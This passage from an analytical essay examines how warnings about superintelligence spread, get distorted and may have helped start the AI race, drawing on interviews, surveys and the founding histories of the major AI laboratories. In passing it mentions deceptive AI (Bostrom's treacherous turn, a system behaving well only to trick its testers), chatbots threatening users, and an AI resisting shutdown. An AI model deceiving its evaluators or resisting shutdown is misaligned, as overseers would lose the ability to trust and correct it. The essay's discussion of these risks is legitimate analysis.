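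The researchers also held 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Thirteen people took part both times. The participants included data scientists, managers, engineers and a salesman, and half lived in the United States. The first author found them through the attendance lists of AI events on LinkedIn, and analysed all 49 hours of recordings himself. What these professionals tell other people matters because, in the two-step flow, people like them pass ideas about AI on to those they know. Recruiting from event lists probably favoured the more sociable and career-minded among them.

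The interviewees repeatedly said they struggled to keep up with the pace of change, explain AI to people outside their own group, decide who was responsible for its effects, and weigh one goal against another. On the pace of change, an AI policy manager said in 2023 that he had trouble "thinking beyond the weekend".

When they explained their work, many of them replaced it with something familiar. Meera told her family that she sold data. Deepak, a data scientist, let his relatives believe that he did something like software engineering, because several of his uncles worked in that field and, like him, spent the day on a laptop. Unlike Bartlett's volunteers, who had turned canoes into rowing boats without meaning to, Deepak knew what he was leaving out, so in a small way he was deliberately limiting detail. If one of the uncles then tells a neighbour what Deepak does, any further loss of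 detail is passive filtering.

Colleagues could be as hard to reach as relatives. Eoin, an entrepreneur, couldn't rely on basic statistical ideas when trying to persuade executives that data was useful. Simon, who sold AI tools for customer service, described a case suggesting that even people skilled with computers can misunderstand AI. A bank's technical staff had set out to build an all-purpose "God bot", but when he typed that his laptop was broken, it told him to ring the IT department.

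Three continuing arguments about AI also appeared in the interviews and the texts. One is over whether systems should follow rules written by experts or learn from vast amounts of data. Another is over whether AI is more like a tool or a coworker. The third, over whether to slow its development or speed it up, bears most directly on public warnings. Interviewees who wanted caution spoke of racial bias, environmental damage and the concentration of power in a few companies, and several were disappointed in regulators. Those who thought moral questions were already settled or none of their business tended to favour faster development. Interviewees who engaged with the moral questions usually stressed either the benefits or the dangers. One engineer, Sergio, said that words like "catastrophic" made him "switch off completely".

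Anthis and colleagues conclude that nuance tends to disappear as a message reaches a more varied audience, and suggest that a warning might lose its call for regulation along the way and end up exciting investors. They say they did not measure how frames affect AI development. Their interviews can show that a professional finds AI hard to explain, but the researchers did not study the people who heard the explanation. The sample also leaves out anyone who doesn't speak English or use LinkedIn. Still, unlike the chain experiments, the interviews show people shortening an idea on purpose for listeners they know well.

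### Education and the knowledge gap

Some people may also be more likely than others to receive a message in the first place. In 1970 Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien proposed in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* that when the media give a subject more coverage, people of higher social status learn about it faster than others, so the gap in knowledge widens even though everyone learns something. One of their examples was the belief that people would reach the moon, which polls had tracked since 1949 and which spread fastest among the college-educated.

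They offered several reasons. Educated people read more easily and already know more about most subjects. They also seek out information about public affairs and know more people who discuss them. Newspapers, which carried most science news at the time, were written largely for educated readers. Only the first two reasons concern how hard the subject is.

Later tests supported part of the idea. In 1975 the same three researchers reported that the gap could shrink when a local issue provoked conflict, since everyone then had a reason to pay attention. Genova and Greenberg (1979), in *Interests in News and the Knowledge Gap*, found that people's interest in a story predicted their knowledge of it better than their education did. Hwang and Jeong (2009), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Gap Hypothesis*, combined 35 years of studies and found an average correlation of 0.28 between education and knowledge.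 This is a modest link, and education alone would account for about 8% of the differences in people's knowledge. They did not find that the gap generally grew with time or publicity, though that growth was the most distinctive part of the original claim.

Campaigners therefore have little reason to think that wide publicity about AI would benefit only graduates. People who never read about AI might learn more from a local dispute over a data centre than from another long article.

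### Who holds the detailed argument

People who know the argument about superintelligence in detail are an unusual group. In surveys of effective altruists by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, most respondents are young and male, and a large majority have a degree or are studying for one. LessWrong's surveys of its readers have had similar results, with computing the most common line of work. Both sets of surveys rely on volunteers, who mostly hear about them through the community's own websites and newsletters, so the results describe committed members better than casual readers. Many effective altruists care mainly about poverty or animal welfare and may know little about AI.

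Popular versions reach a far larger audience. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller, as Bostrom's book had. In 2025 a video by 80,000 Hours about *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superintelligence might arrive, drew several million views on YouTube. Long podcast interviews are free and need no specialist training to follow. But sales and view counts don't measure how educated the audience was, or how many people got past the first chapter or the first few minutes.

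The difficulty of the argument probably explains part of what the surveys found, since it has many steps and people with more education are used to following long arguments. But difficulty can't easily explain why most of the people in Field's survey, despite their background in AI, were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, because the basic idea is much simpler than most of what they do at work. Most of them had apparently never come across it, or had not cared to look into it.

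Interest may explain more. LessWrong's readers chose to spend their evenings on long posts about AI, and they might have done so even without a degree. Sergio, an engineer, could surely follow the argument, but he stops listening when it turns to catastrophe. Spare time must matter too, since even a clever person with two jobs and small children is unlikely to read a 400-page book about future AI.

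Social networks may also have affected who heard the argument. It began among philosophers and programmers, and if opinion leaders resemble the people they influence, it would have spread first to others in those fields. The AI safety community's jargon and close ties would strengthen this effect, and its members tend to work where most of their colleagues would also have degrees.

Deliberate recruitment produces the same pattern. 80,000 Hours aims its career advice mainly at students and recent graduates, and the Centre for Effective Altruism has given extra support to groups at a small number of leading universities. This made practical sense when the field needed researchers. But when an organisation recruits at universities, we can't infer from its members' education who else could have understood the argument.

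The four explanations can all be partly true, and surveys of existing members can't separate them. The difference matters because only difficulty gives advocates a reason to think that a wider public couldn't follow the full argument. Lack of interest might change if AI began to affect people's jobs, and advocates could recruit elsewhere. An experiment could help settle the question by teaching the full argument to people with and without degrees, allowing plenty of time for questions, and testing them a month later. If both groups remembered it about equally well, the present audience would be narrow more because of where advocates have looked for listeners than because of the argument itself.

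## The case for careful channels

If an idea loses most of its detail within a few retellings, an obvious remedy is to share it only where the detail is likely to survive. In May 2017 Vaughan, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, argued for doing this with effective altruism's ideas in general. The case is arguably stronger for AI risk, because a garbled account may lead someone to decide to build the dangerous system first, which is worse than giving to the wrong charity after hearing a garbled account of effective altruism.

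### The fidelity model

Vaughan thought newspapers distorted effective altruism by leaving out what they had no room for. This differs a little from the party game he starts from, in which a message gets garbled as children whisper it along a line. Because the movement's ideas depend on one another, leaving some out changed the meaning of the rest. In one version that came back to him, effective altruists should earn as much as possible and give it to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

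Vaughan judges a channel by its breadth (how many ideas it has room for), its depth (how much nuance it allows), its environment (whether people there are likely to change their minds) and its feedback (whether the speaker can adjust the message over time). A political quarrel on Twitter fails on all four, while a long conversation in person does well on them. In conversation, a friend who doesn't see why an AI would resist being switched off can ask, instead of leaving with the idea that it must hate people. Books have plenty of breadth and depth but provide little feedback, though he still counts them and podcasts among the better channels.

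His main example is "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The full argument covers who would otherwise do the job, whether the person is better suited to something else, and what skills they would gain. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, set out this argument in 15 journal pages. When he and others took a simple version to the press, they got headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." They had expected some distortion but hoped that reaching more readers would outweigh it. A year after Vaughan's post, Todd (2018) reported in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* that many people still thought 80,000 Hours was mainly about earning to give, although its staff had often said that other options were usually better.

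Vaughan also mentions dilution, though he is unsure how serious it is. Effective altruists call a cause high-impact if it is large, neglected and solvable, and has strong evidence or arguments behind it. After enough careless retelling, the phrase might mean only that a cause has some evidence and a plausible plan, which could describe most charities. The term "AI safety" could be diluted in the same way. If people came to use it for chatbots that give polite and accurate answers, a company could advertise a safe product without making any progress on controlling a superintelligence.

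### Awareness and inclination

Careless publicity can also make people dislike an idea. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) rates people on awareness, meaning how much they know about a movement, and inclination, meaning how favourably they see it or would see it if they knew more. It distinguishes publicity, which raises awareness, for instance through a stunt that gets into the news, from advocacy, which reaches fewer people but improves their inclination. Its example of advocacy is a persuasive opinion piece in a newspaper, so the model doesn't rule out the mass media.

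He imagines a movement with 10,000 members that gains ten a day and will eventually reach a million. A controversial stunt would bring in 300 people at once, but put off 1% of everyone who might ever join. This seems a bargain at first, since 1% of the present membership is only 100 people. Over the long run it looks much worse:

gain = 990,000 future members × 30 days ≈ 81,000 years of work

loss = 10,000 members × 20 years = 200,000 years of work

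The gain comes from reaching each later stage of growth a month sooner. The loss covers only the first 20 years after the movement stops growing. The 1% is made up for the example, and the result depends heavily on it. If the stunt put off 0.4% instead, the gain and the loss would be about equal.

Cotton-Barratt lists several conditions under which publicity is the better choice. One that matters a great deal for AI is that work done soon is worth much more than work done later. The stunt does most of its harm after the movement has finished growing. If superintelligence arrives before then, the movement avoids that harm but still gets the 300 recruits' help. People who expect superintelligence within a few years therefore have less reason to protect their movement's long-term reputation. But he thinks avoiding controversy is especially important when the work needs political consensus, as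 a law to slow an industry usually does.

In a 2017 foreword he added that large movements are harder to coordinate, so the ideal community for some problems may be quite small. That advice suits research better than campaigning. The Centre for Effective Altruism found attitudes harder to change than ignorance, and deliberately limited its audience by concentrating on informing people who were already well disposed.

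### Reasons for caution about AI

Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, recorded the reasons people gave him for not taking AI safety to the public. Most people in the field thought that only research was useful yet, and that even approaching elites should wait. The reasons included that nobody knew how to make an advanced AI safe, so campaigners had no agreed policy to ask for. Another was that regulation might restrict careful developers while careless ones carried on. Nearly all the problems were also said to lie in the future, so working on AI safety in 2017 was like working on climate change in 1900.

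Freitas-Groff thought these answers had merit but wasn't convinced that public outreach would do harm. He thought governments could already encourage the main developers to coordinate and start building institutions that would be useful later. He also expected careful, friendly outreach to cause less polarisation than confrontation would.

Two of the reasons for delay are weaker now. Campaigners have specific requests, such as licences or a halt to training, even though nobody has solved alignment, and few people would still compare the present with 1900. The worry about regulation is as strong as before, but it applies mainly to national laws that careless developers can escape by moving abroad. Someone who shares it could still campaign for an international agreement.

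Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives reasons that depend less on the date, because they concern what people do when they accept only half of an argument. Suppose you want to persuade a friend that AI could soon be extremely powerful, and that building it in a hurry would therefore be dangerous. You have to start with its power, or she won't care about the danger, but the power is easier to understand. She may accept that part, miss the rest, and rush to help her country build AI first. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen in several significant cases, but he gives no examples, so outsiders can't check.

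He is therefore wary of people spreading either of two kinds of message alone. One is that AI will be very important and may arrive soon. The other is that AI is dangerous, with no explanation of how, or with only the risks that are easiest to grasp. Calling AI dangerous also suggests that it is powerful, so a vague warning can have the same effect as praise.

A vague warning can also lead to false reassurance. If people think AI is dangerous because chatbots sometimes threaten their users, they may relax once developers train the threats away and incidents become rare. But a more capable system might behave well only to trick its testers, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. People who knew only about the threats would have no reason to ask how developers could tell such a system from a safe one.

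Karnofsky wants listeners to understand the subject well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed discussion. He expects repeated conversations between people who know each other to achieve this better than viral posts. He welcomes posts on Facebook and Twitter from people who can explain the difficult parts there, and he isn't asking anyone to keep quiet. One reader complained that his essay itself depended on five or ten others, and suspected that long reading lists can protect weak ideas from critics. This is a real drawback of insisting on fidelity, because anyone who rejects the argument can be told to read more.

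### Whether first impressions last

Waiting for a better version makes sense only if a bad one is hard to replace, a problem Todd calls "lock-in". He argues that articles and websites stay online for years and first impressions are hard to change, so an early mistake can damage later efforts. He was writing mainly about China, where one possible translation of "existential risk" looks very similar to the name of a computer game. He advised starting with a few local people who understood the ideas, testing texts on them, and only then publishing.

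A member of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which worked in Germany and Switzerland, replied that its experience matched Todd's. Journalists there kept asking about donations, whatever the interviewee wanted to discuss. They also kept quoting the philosopher Peter Singer's views on infanticide, and the foundation found it very hard to counter the impression that effective altruism was just Singer's philosophy in practice.

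These are anecdotes from people who were trying to correct an impression and hadn't managed it. But experiments support the same worry, since people kept blaming chemicals for a fire even after accepting that there were none. Research on psychological inoculation supports it less directly. CREST's *A psychological vaccine against misinformation* explains that people resist a misleading message better if they have first seen a weakened version of it, with a warning and a persuasive refutation. In The Conversation's *Inoculation theory*, a psychologist describes a similar approach in his own work. A weak argument for AI risk might make people resist a good one in the same way.

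But in these methods, people receive the refutation along with the weak dose, while a bad article about AI may contain no refutation at all. A reader could supply her own refutation, such as that someone would switch the AI off, and then ignore the full argument because she thinks she has already answered it. This is plausible, but research on misinformation can't show that it happens with AI risk. Early contact might also help. Karnofsky thinks many people avoid the subject because it seems weird, and that they would be more willing to take it seriously if they heard it discussed more often.

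David Moss, replying to Todd, doubted that lock-in was as strong among individuals as among the general public. People who had read an outdated book on effective altruism could presumably read a newer one. He also pointed out that the improved version would need updating within a few years, so waiting would mean several years of delay for a somewhat better message. In 2022 Todd conceded that he might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures, and thought the movement had become better placed for mass outreach. He still considered his argument important for countries such as China and Russia.

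### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 180 people at Harvard. He talked for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections Kestin had collected beforehand. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and so might understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. This was a good channel by Vaughan's four tests, though not as good as a private conversation.

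*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares survey answers from the same 89 people before and after the event. They chose from seven ranges to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each range. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer.

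Those who had known less about the subject moved further:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among the self-described experts came from only two people. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey. The study had no control group. Its second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares was both the speaker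 and an author of the study.

The survey also measured persuasion rather than fidelity. None of the questions tested whether people understood why an AI might resist shutdown, or how much confidence the argument justifies. After roughly an hour, the newcomers' confidence in their own estimates had risen by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. Supporters of careful channels should be a little uneasy about that increase, even if campaigners might welcome it. No comparable group watched a two-minute video instead, so the results can't show that the longer format did any better.

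These results also can't settle whether first impressions lock in. People who had heard more about AI risk changed their views less, which may be because their first impressions had hardened or because they already knew most of what Soares said. Anyone permanently put off the subject by a crude version of the ideas probably wouldn't have attended.

### What people hear in the meantime

*Revisiting EA's media policy*, a 2022 forum post, objects that the fidelity model rested on a few anecdotes, and that nobody had publicly reviewed it after five years of use. Its author also complains that advice to avoid reporters stops only a movement's friends from talking to them, so people hear the critics' version. After a friend advised against talking to an *Economist* journalist, he helped turn the journalist away from a hotel for effective altruists in Blackpool. The article appeared anyway, and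 ended with a neighbouring hotelier complaining about the noise.

*Translating EA online content* gives another example. A German web search for "longtermism", the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority, turned up two newspaper articles that presented it as unrealistic and potentially dangerous, but no explanation by anyone who held the view. If people who worry about superintelligence kept to long texts and private conversations, the public would similarly learn about it from films, sceptical columnists and companies selling AI.

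Some campaigners accept the fidelity model but think it is a reason to use social media. They think books and conversations should remain the main channels, but other people will summarise an argument online whether or not its author does, and even a well-meaning summary may miss the point, so the author can at least post a better one. A short thread can also lead people to an essay they would never have looked for. The usual reply is that platforms reward the most provocative version of an idea, and that researchers can waste hours correcting strangers. It would help both sides to know how many people who see a thread go on to read the essay.

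Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended the advice against talking to journalists and compared it to advice against smoking. He wrote that almost everyone he knew who had given an interview about the community regretted it because reporters had twisted their words. Other people in the same discussion had been happy with their coverage. John Maxwell, another commenter, noted that everyone needed to compare the article that appeared with the one that would have appeared without the interview. He suggested, half-jokingly, tossing a coin to decide whether to accept each request.

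Todd had some evidence that the movement could manage without the press. In a survey of effective altruists, the largest group had come through personal referral, and the media had played a comparatively small part. But we would expect that result from a movement that avoided the media. The result also concerns recruiting committed members, whereas campaigners who want a law passed mostly need people who will support it without joining anything.

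A distorted message can still do good. *Revisiting EA's media policy* points out that Singer argued for animal welfare, but much of the public took up other ideas, such as animal rights or eating less meat. The author thinks animals are better off as a result. Similarly, a voter who supports strict testing of AI because she fears evil robots has misunderstood the argument but still supports what many of its proponents want. Karnofsky's friend has understood more than this voter but does more harm. The case for careful channels is therefore much stronger for messages about how powerful AI will be than for messages about why people should control it, because people who misunderstand messages about AI's power are more likely to do harm.

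Relying on a few trusted speakers is also risky. According to the same post, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the few effective altruists the movement encouraged to speak to the media. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the scandal gave many people their first impression of effective altruism.

### The Centre changes course

Three years later the Centre for Effective Altruism had changed approach. In *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026, Robinson and Howie (2025) admitted that the movement had done too little to explain itself to outsiders and that "we've let critics define us". They planned to expand media relations and marketing and reach a wider audience. They also cited research showing that few people knew much about effective altruism, and inferred that public opinion of it was far from fixed. This counts against the strongest version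 of lock-in, though lock-in could still hold for people who heard a bad version and remember it.

The results so far are modest. In early 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reported 15% more social media followers and a redesigned website, but no important effect yet on how outsiders see the movement. The communications team had grown from one person to three, short of the planned seven. For 2026 the Centre hoped to pitch stories to journalists and use podcasts and social media more, a large change from its 2017 policy. But it changed course mainly to recover from FTX, not because anyone had shown that short formats preserve detail. Its strategy also concerns effective altruism as a whole, so it doesn't settle how to talk about superintelligence.

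hbesceli (2026), a former staff member, disagrees with the change. In *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli argues that the Centre now promotes a flattering account of the movement at the expense of an accurate one, and treats a loss of trust as a brand problem. A longer format wouldn't fix this, because someone whose job is to improve an organisation's image can leave out awkward facts in a three-hour podcast as easily as in a headline.

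## The case that warnings feed the race

Sharing an idea about AI risk through careful channels protects it from distortion, but doesn't help if a listener understands the idea perfectly and decides to build the AI it describes. Some people who fear superintelligence believe this has happened more than once, and that warnings about AI helped start the race to develop it.

Bostrom's account of attention hazards offers a general explanation. Someone who wants to do harm has to search for a good method among countless options. Public discussion of the most dangerous methods greatly shortens that search, even if every fact in it was already in print. Bostrom adds that further discussion of a familiar idea can still do harm by making people rank it as more important. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can do the same, because they suggest that it is valuable. He allows that studying existential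 risk might itself do more harm than good, though he says one likes to believe otherwise.

Unlike the adversary in Bostrom's examples, who wants a weapon, the founder of an AI company usually wants to cure diseases or get rich, and would be appalled to kill anyone. But it's hard to explain how a superintelligence could overpower humanity without describing something that would be enormously useful to anyone who could control it, and that therefore appeals to investors in a way a lethal pathogen doesn't.

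### How a warning loses its second half

As a warning spreads, people may repeat that superintelligence is coming but leave out the call for regulation. Anthis and colleagues think this shorter message could spread further because it suits investors and entrepreneurs who want to be at the frontier of an important technology. Investors can also act on the prediction immediately, but they can't pass a law regulating the technology and may not want one.

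A reader of *AGI Hype*, a forum essay about the AI industry, made the same complaint from the speaker's side. Suppose he believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent and could cause extinction, and that people should therefore stop building it. He asked how he could get anyone to take that conclusion seriously when policymakers and funders seemed to treat it as empty words.

Anthis and colleagues ask other researchers to test this mechanism, and their only historical example is the founding of OpenAI. The experiments on triclosan give some reason to doubt the mechanism, since negative statements about the chemical outlasted positive ones as people passed them on. By analogy, the public might remember that superintelligence could kill everyone and forget the rest. But even then, a handful of enthusiasts with money or technical skill would be enough for the mechanism to work.

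### Whether fear and the race sustain each other

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the idea that AGI will bring doom has "to some extent, a symbiotic relationship" with the idea of racing to build it. Both start from the premise that AI will become powerful enough within our lifetimes to decide humanity's future. Someone who accepts this and considers himself responsible may feel safer leading the race. Advances in AI, in turn, make the danger easier to imagine. Kulveit thought that ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 had probably spread more worry than all the AI safety community's earlier outreach combined.

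His remark inspired *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a forum post named after a parasite that moves between rodents and cats. Infected rodents lose their fear of cats, a cat eats them, and the parasite reproduces inside the cat. The post proposes that talk of doom speeds up work on AI, and that progress in AI then spreads the talk of doom. It offers seven pieces of evidence:

1. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.
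2. Engineers who hear about doom might find the technology irresistible or inevitable and go to work on it.
3. Funders and executives might see a huge opportunity in it.
4. Progress in AI makes warnings seem more relevant.
5. People who worry about doom follow and discuss each advance closely.
6. The two gain and lose status together. Yudkowsky had written about the danger for many years, but got an article in *Time* and a TED talk only after AI had advanced significantly.
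7. Ideas spread better when they have an opponent.

Most of this list doesn't show that warnings cause harm. In the fourth and sixth points, progress in AI draws attention to the warnings, as we would expect if the warnings were sensible. The sixth also has a simpler explanation, because a striking new chatbot would attract both investors and television producers even if neither group influenced the other. The second and third describe what people might do, without naming anyone who did it. Apart from the general points about discussion and conflict, only Altman's remark remains. The author professes confidence in the individual facts but admits to having less in the theory, and adds that the theory could be true whether or not AI threatens humanity.

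### One founder among a hundred listeners

An example with invented numbers shows how a persuasive warning could still backfire. Suppose 100 people hear it. Ninety-nine become more cautious, and each of them delays the arrival of superintelligence by an average of one day, perhaps by turning down a job or writing to a politician. The hundredth founds a laboratory that brings superintelligence forward by a year:

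99 × 1 day − 1 × 365 days = −266 days

The warning persuaded 99% of its audience but still sped up development by almost nine months. Someone who only surveyed the audience would conclude that the warning had been a great success.

Different assumptions about influence reverse the result:

| Invented case | Delay from the 99 | Speed-up from the founder | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cautious listener delays development by one day | 99 days | 365 days | 266 days faster |
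| Each delays it by five days | 495 days | 365 days | 130 days slower |
| Each delays it by one day, but someone else would have founded a similar laboratory one month later | 99 days | about 30 days | 69 days slower |

In the first case, the effects would balance if each cautious listener caused a delay of about 3.7 days. The number of people on each side therefore matters much less than how much each of them can do. One of the 99 might be a minister who secures a treaty that delays development by ten years, and then the founder's effect would hardly matter. The third row depends on what would have happened without the warning. If the founder was going to start a laboratory anyway, the warning didn't speed anything up.

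Adding up days in this way has limits. Each additional supporter doesn't have the same political influence, because a law may fail with 40% support and pass with 55%. The same warning might also persuade talented people to work on alignment, which could make humanity safer even if superintelligence arrives sooner. Still, a campaigner who can't estimate any of these effects has no reason to assume that persuading most of the audience is enough.

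### How the laboratories began

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and that "certainly he got many of us interested in AGI". Yudkowsky had also "helped deepmind get funded", Altman wrote, "at a time when AGI was extremely outside the overton window" (the range of ideas that respectable people take seriously), and "was critical in the decision to start openai". According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a newspaper profile of Yudkowsky, Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

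Altman was in a position to know why he started OpenAI. But he was also teasing a critic, and it suits him to suggest that the best-known opponent of his work is partly responsible for it. The part about DeepMind is easier to check. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the company's founders, met their first major funder at a conference that MIRI organised. Yudkowsky and Soares confirm this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they list it among effects they now regard "with ambivalence or regret". The meeting took place in 2010, and the funder was the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

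It is less clear that a warning brought them together. Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten superintelligence. He realised in 2001 that it might not turn out friendly, and in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard. So he was worried well before 2010, but he still moved among people who were excited about the future. *Timeline of AI safety* says the field was then closely tied to techno-utopianism, and names Thiel as one of its main funders. Lawfare traces both the hopes and the fears to the writer Vernor Vinge's idea of a "Singularity", a point at which machines smarter than humans would change humanity's fate.

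Legg took the danger seriously. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century. He had commented on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong, and had won a prize from MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. But one reader of the toxoplasma post doubts that these ties show influence. Legg had helped to popularise the term "AGI" and wrote technical papers about machine intelligence, so he and the people at LessWrong may simply have come from the same circle. DeepMind gained an introduction to an investor from that circle, but a conference without any warnings could have provided that too.

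OpenAI is a stronger case. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In May, in an email that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he told Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In June he told an audience that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

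Altman had therefore heard the warning in full. He kept the part about extinction but rejected the belief that anyone could prevent the technology. He had also heard the advice that was supposed to follow. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they spoke to Altman and Musk before the two men co-founded OpenAI, and told them that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger.

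When OpenAI was announced in December 2015, it promised to develop AI for the benefit of "humanity as a whole" and to distribute it as widely as possible. *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay republished by the Future of Life Institute, objected at once. It imagined a bomb that anyone could build from old car parts, but that would destroy half the world if its maker got a detail wrong. In this scenario, the authorities worry that one country might monopolise such weapons, so they post the instructions to every household. OpenAI's founders feared that the wrong people would control AI, but the essay argued that sharing it more fairly does nothing for safety if nobody can control it.

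Later emails show the same fear of a rival. In 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that their goal was to make the future good and avoid a dictatorship based on AGI, and noted that he was worried about Hassabis creating one. Gregory, in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter accompanying a podcast series, describes another email that year in which Sutskever told Musk that the world was not prepared for the coming changes and proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Less than a week later Musk, who was funding OpenAI at the time, told a meeting of American governors that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes" and asked them to regulate it.

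These emails are good evidence of what the founders told one another, but both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to publish the ones that helped their case. The emails also show only some of the founders' motives. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Thiel's complaint about technological stagnation helped turn Altman towards "hard tech", including AI, while Altman was running the start-up investor Y Combinator. That motive has nothing to do with fear, and ambition must have played a part too, as it does in most companies.

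Worry about AI also helped fund Anthropic. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had supported AI safety research since its early days, led the first round of investment, and Bankman-Fried led the second. Anthropic has argued that safety research on the most powerful models requires access to them, which gives a safety-minded company a reason to build them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that before Amodei joined OpenAI, they had advised him against making AI systems ever larger.

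People who worried about AI also helped the laboratories after they had started. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined its board in the hope of making it safer. A comment on *What just happened?*, a retrospective on alignment research, says some writers blame this funding for making the world's situation worse. The retrospective focuses on how the idea of "alignment research" came to serve the development of more capable AI at all three laboratories. One likely example is training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop this method, which later made ChatGPT pleasant to use. If this help sped up the race, it did so through research and money rather than through warnings.

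### Whether the race needed a warning

Much of the technology the laboratories depended on came from people who had no particular interest in superintelligence. Nvidia developed powerful graphics chips mainly for video games. In 2012 a neural network trained on two Nvidia chips won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu were soon bidding for the tiny company its inventors had founded. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. All of this would probably have happened without Yudkowsky's writing.

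Several readers of the toxoplasma post make this argument. One says that market forces would have produced AGI sooner or later, so the only choice was whether to have it with or without a warning. Another accepts that Yudkowsky may have mattered to OpenAI, but isn't sure that OpenAI mattered much to progress in AI. A third compares blaming the early warnings with blaming Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima. This reader adds that even Einstein's later letter urging President Roosevelt to act can't be judged without asking what would have happened otherwise.

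Companies raced for customers after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It gained users very quickly, and Google hurried to release a rival. But we can't conclude from this that the race would have happened without warnings, because OpenAI made ChatGPT. If Altman is right that fear of AI was critical to the founding of OpenAI, then that fear also helped cause ChatGPT. Google already had a capable chatbot but had kept it from the public, so without OpenAI the public might have waited longer to use one.

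Bostrom wrote that merely demonstrating that something is possible can help others achieve it, as the first atomic bomb did, and ChatGPT also had this effect. His discussion of military research adds another reason to worry about an early start. A country may be unable to keep its weapons secret once they are more than about one generation ahead of its rivals', so inventing each generation sooner leaves its lead unchanged and gives everyone more dangerous weapons earlier. An AI company that releases a better model to stay ahead may likewise just raise the standard its competitors have to meet.

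The founders' worries therefore probably brought the race forward, but nobody has measured by how much. A laboratory that advanced the field by ten years would be a terrible result for people trying to gain time. If Google or another company would have reached the same point six months later, the warnings did little damage, and any safety research they inspired may have outweighed it. To find out, someone would have to estimate how quickly Google would have moved without a rival, and even its managers might not know.

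Some early evidence suggests that warnings could also discourage investment. In *The Scouts*, a podcast episode about the period between Google's purchase of DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI, a speaker recalls that many AI researchers felt threatened by people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom and worried that talk of danger would hurt their funding. They were wrong about the funding, but the people who knew the field best did not expect warnings to attract investors.

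### Danger as advertising

Some critics think that AI companies talk about danger because it makes their products seem powerful, which attracts money. *AGI Hype* calls the industry's talk of AGI a marketing strategy, a way to raise funds and a distraction for policymakers. It argues that if AGI arrives, the consequences for the companies are unclear whichever rules governments have passed. If it doesn't arrive, rules for today's AI would limit the industry's power, while rules aimed at AGI would leave it free to profit from ordinary products. A company that cared only about profit would therefore want politicians to concentrate on AGI.

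This works for vague promises to deal with AGI when it comes, but not for a halt to training or strict licensing, which would cost the companies a great deal even if AGI never arrived. The companies have not generally welcomed strict rules. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models.

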